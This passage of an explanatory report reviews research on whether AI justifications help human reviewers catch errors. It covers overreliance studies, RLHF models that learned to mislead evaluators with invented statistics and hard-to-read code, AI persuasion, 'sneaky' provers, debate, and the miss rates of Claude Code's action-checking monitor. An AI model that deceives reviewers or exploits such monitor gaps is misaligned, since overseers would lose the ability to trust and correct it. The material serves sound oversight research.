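Every suggestion in that experiment came with an explanation, so the suggestion alone might have caused the drop to 8%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared suggestions with and without explanations. The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. People with AI assistance saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw reasons, given as highlighted words in a review or a short argument about a logic question. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it brought little advantage.

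When shown only the AI system's answer and confidence, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the system alone and 82% for people working alone. Adding reasons for the system's answer barely changed the overall result, at 88%. But on both beer reviews and logic questions, the reasons made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

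On book reviews, however, reasons improved people's accuracy on the system's errors by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these errors were easy to spot and that people became wary after seeing them. Participants found out after each answer whether it was right, whereas someone who approves an agent's action may not find out for months.

People's opinions of the reasons were a poor guide to whether the reasons improved accuracy. On the logic questions, one group saw expert-written arguments, with a counterargument when the system was unsure. In this group, 63% found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

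### When reasons make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. They treat overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI system's answer or accept it unchecked, and tends to choose the option that gives the most benefit for the effort. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only if they make checking much easier than the alternatives.

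Five studies with 731 people tested whether an AI system's explanations help people catch its errors. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted line along the suggested route. If the exit was wrong, the line ran through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following a line was far easier than solving the maze. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no reasons. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

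Mazes are an unusually favourable case for justifications because every wrong answer came with a line that visibly broke the rules. In the disk example, the claim that no application has connected in 90 days looks the same whether it is true or false. To make a false claim similarly visible to the reviewer, software would have to compare it with the production database's log and mark the mismatch.

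### Training a model to win approval

Reviewers' decisions can also influence the justifications they see later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If convincing wrong answers score well, the first model may learn to produce them.

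In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the text. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. During training, the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

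| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators put in at least as much effort afterward as before. The trained reading model's arguments included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

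Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model. The reward model never received the text, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model being trained received too little of the text to have the information needed for 86% to 88% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, complete texts and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate.

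The missing text doesn't explain everything. When Chandna and colleagues truncated the texts again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which Wen and colleagues had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They are more relevant when a company trains an agent on approvals from reviewers who never open the log, which creates the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warned about. Like a reward model that can't see the text, these reviewers can reward a justification only for how convincing it sounds.

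### Persuasive claims and true claims

A convincing justification would be good evidence if true claims persuaded people more than false ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in four experiments with 6,923 people. Language models argued for British policies in text conversations, and people rated their agreement before and after. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, though the debaters had researched the topics and could earn bonuses. In a test with real donations, a model increased giving to a children's charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

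The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of false claims was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. In earlier experiments with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*).

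Persuasive justifications are not reliably false either, since some models in the 2026 experiments made more accurate claims than the human persuaders. How convincing a justification is therefore gives a reviewer very little evidence about whether it is true.

The participants were discussing politics and had no duty to check anything, so a reviewer with access to a log should be harder to mislead. The models' effect on opinion also faded, falling from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. But a reviewer who is misled only briefly can still approve a deletion that should have been refused.

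### Training for reasons that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write reasons that are easy to check, a property that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

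Their alternative trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
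3. A new verifier trains on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before training. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid it by working out the answer in one text and writing the proof for the reader in another. A justification module could do the same.

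The method worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions became hard for people to judge. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, which is another reason not to use the acting model as its own checker.

The training also makes the model good at deceiving people. People found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so a company using the method would have to make sure its agent never took the sneaky role. The company would also need many examples with known answers, which are easy to collect for school mathematics but much harder for decisions about whether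 an engineer's request covers a deletion.

### Two models on opposite sides

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that only the models could read. The models could quote from the stories, and software marked each quote that matched the text. The judges were told to trust only marked quotes.

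The researchers compared debate with a single adviser that argued for one answer. They limited transcripts to 900 words in both formats so that any difference in results wouldn't come from giving the judge more to read.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by writing several versions and having a model select the most convincing. This made model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. Persuasive skill can therefore help a judge if an equally skilled opponent uses that skill to expose errors.

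The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. An agent that is usually right would mislead a reviewer less often. Khan and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

Verified quotes were probably essential to the result. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Even with verified quotes, judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer chose poor ones. Letting people question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

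One advantage of debate over waiting for two models to disagree is that one model must argue against the action even if both would approve it. In the disk example, a model that had to oppose the deletion would have a reason to look at the production database's log. But it would have to oppose harmless deletions just as hard, which could cause needless refusals. Judging a debate also takes time, so debate is better suited to a few irreversible actions than to every tool call.

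### Hiding the agent's reasons from the checking model

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's reasons from the checking model so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. The checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Because it doesn't see the results of earlier calls, it also can't read instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page.

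Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages from the checking model's input. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The checking model needs the user's messages to know what the user authorised, whereas the agent's messages only contain claims about this.

The main information lost is where the agent got its facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it tries to cancel job abc123, the checking model can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. In the disk example, the false claim about 90 days without a connection couldn't mislead the checking model. But if the database really had been idle, the checking model wouldn't receive that evidence either, and it might block a harmless deletion.

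A checking model that can't see the agent's reasons can still produce bad reasons of its own for allowing an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

The checking model works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers yes or no without reasoning. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons in writing and then judges the action again.

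| | Overeager actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

As in the invented example, there are far fewer needless refusals but more missed errors. The reasoning may not be the only cause, because the instructions also become less strict. The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can release a dangerous action but cannot catch one that the filter missed.

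Anthropic considers it useful to monitor the agent's reasoning separately, because an action that looks harmless can have a harmful purpose that is visible only in the reasoning. A system can therefore hide the agent's reasons from the model that approves actions and still show them to a different monitor.

### Features that make a justification useful

The experiments suggest several features for the request that reaches a reviewer:

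- **It makes checking much easier than judging the action from scratch.** In large mazes, a highlighted line reduced overreliance and a written list of steps did not. In the disk example, a link that opens the right connection log would be more useful than a paragraph about how the database is used.
- **It makes a false claim look different from a true one.** Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the line turned blue at the wall, and Khan's judges could see which quotes were genuine.
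- **It includes evidence against the action.** Debate helped Khan's judges, who could not read the story. The counterarguments in Bansal's experiment brought no clear gain in accuracy, perhaps because those participants already had the whole review or question in front of them. An opposing argument is therefore most promising when it brings the reviewer new facts.
- **It appears after the reviewer has thought about the case.** Buçinca and colleagues found that extra effort reduced overreliance, although deciding first worked no better than waiting.
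- **It makes few claims.** Limiting the length and speed of a model's messages removed its advantage over coached debaters. A short justification also leaves the reviewer with less to verify, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether shorter messages help people find errors.
- **It comes from a model whose training rewarded correct and checkable reasons.** Kirchner's helpful prover became easier to judge under such training. A model that earns rewards for approval alone has an incentive to hide its mistakes.

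A company can also use planted errors to test the design of a justification. It would show the justification to only a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and count missed errors and needless refusals separately.
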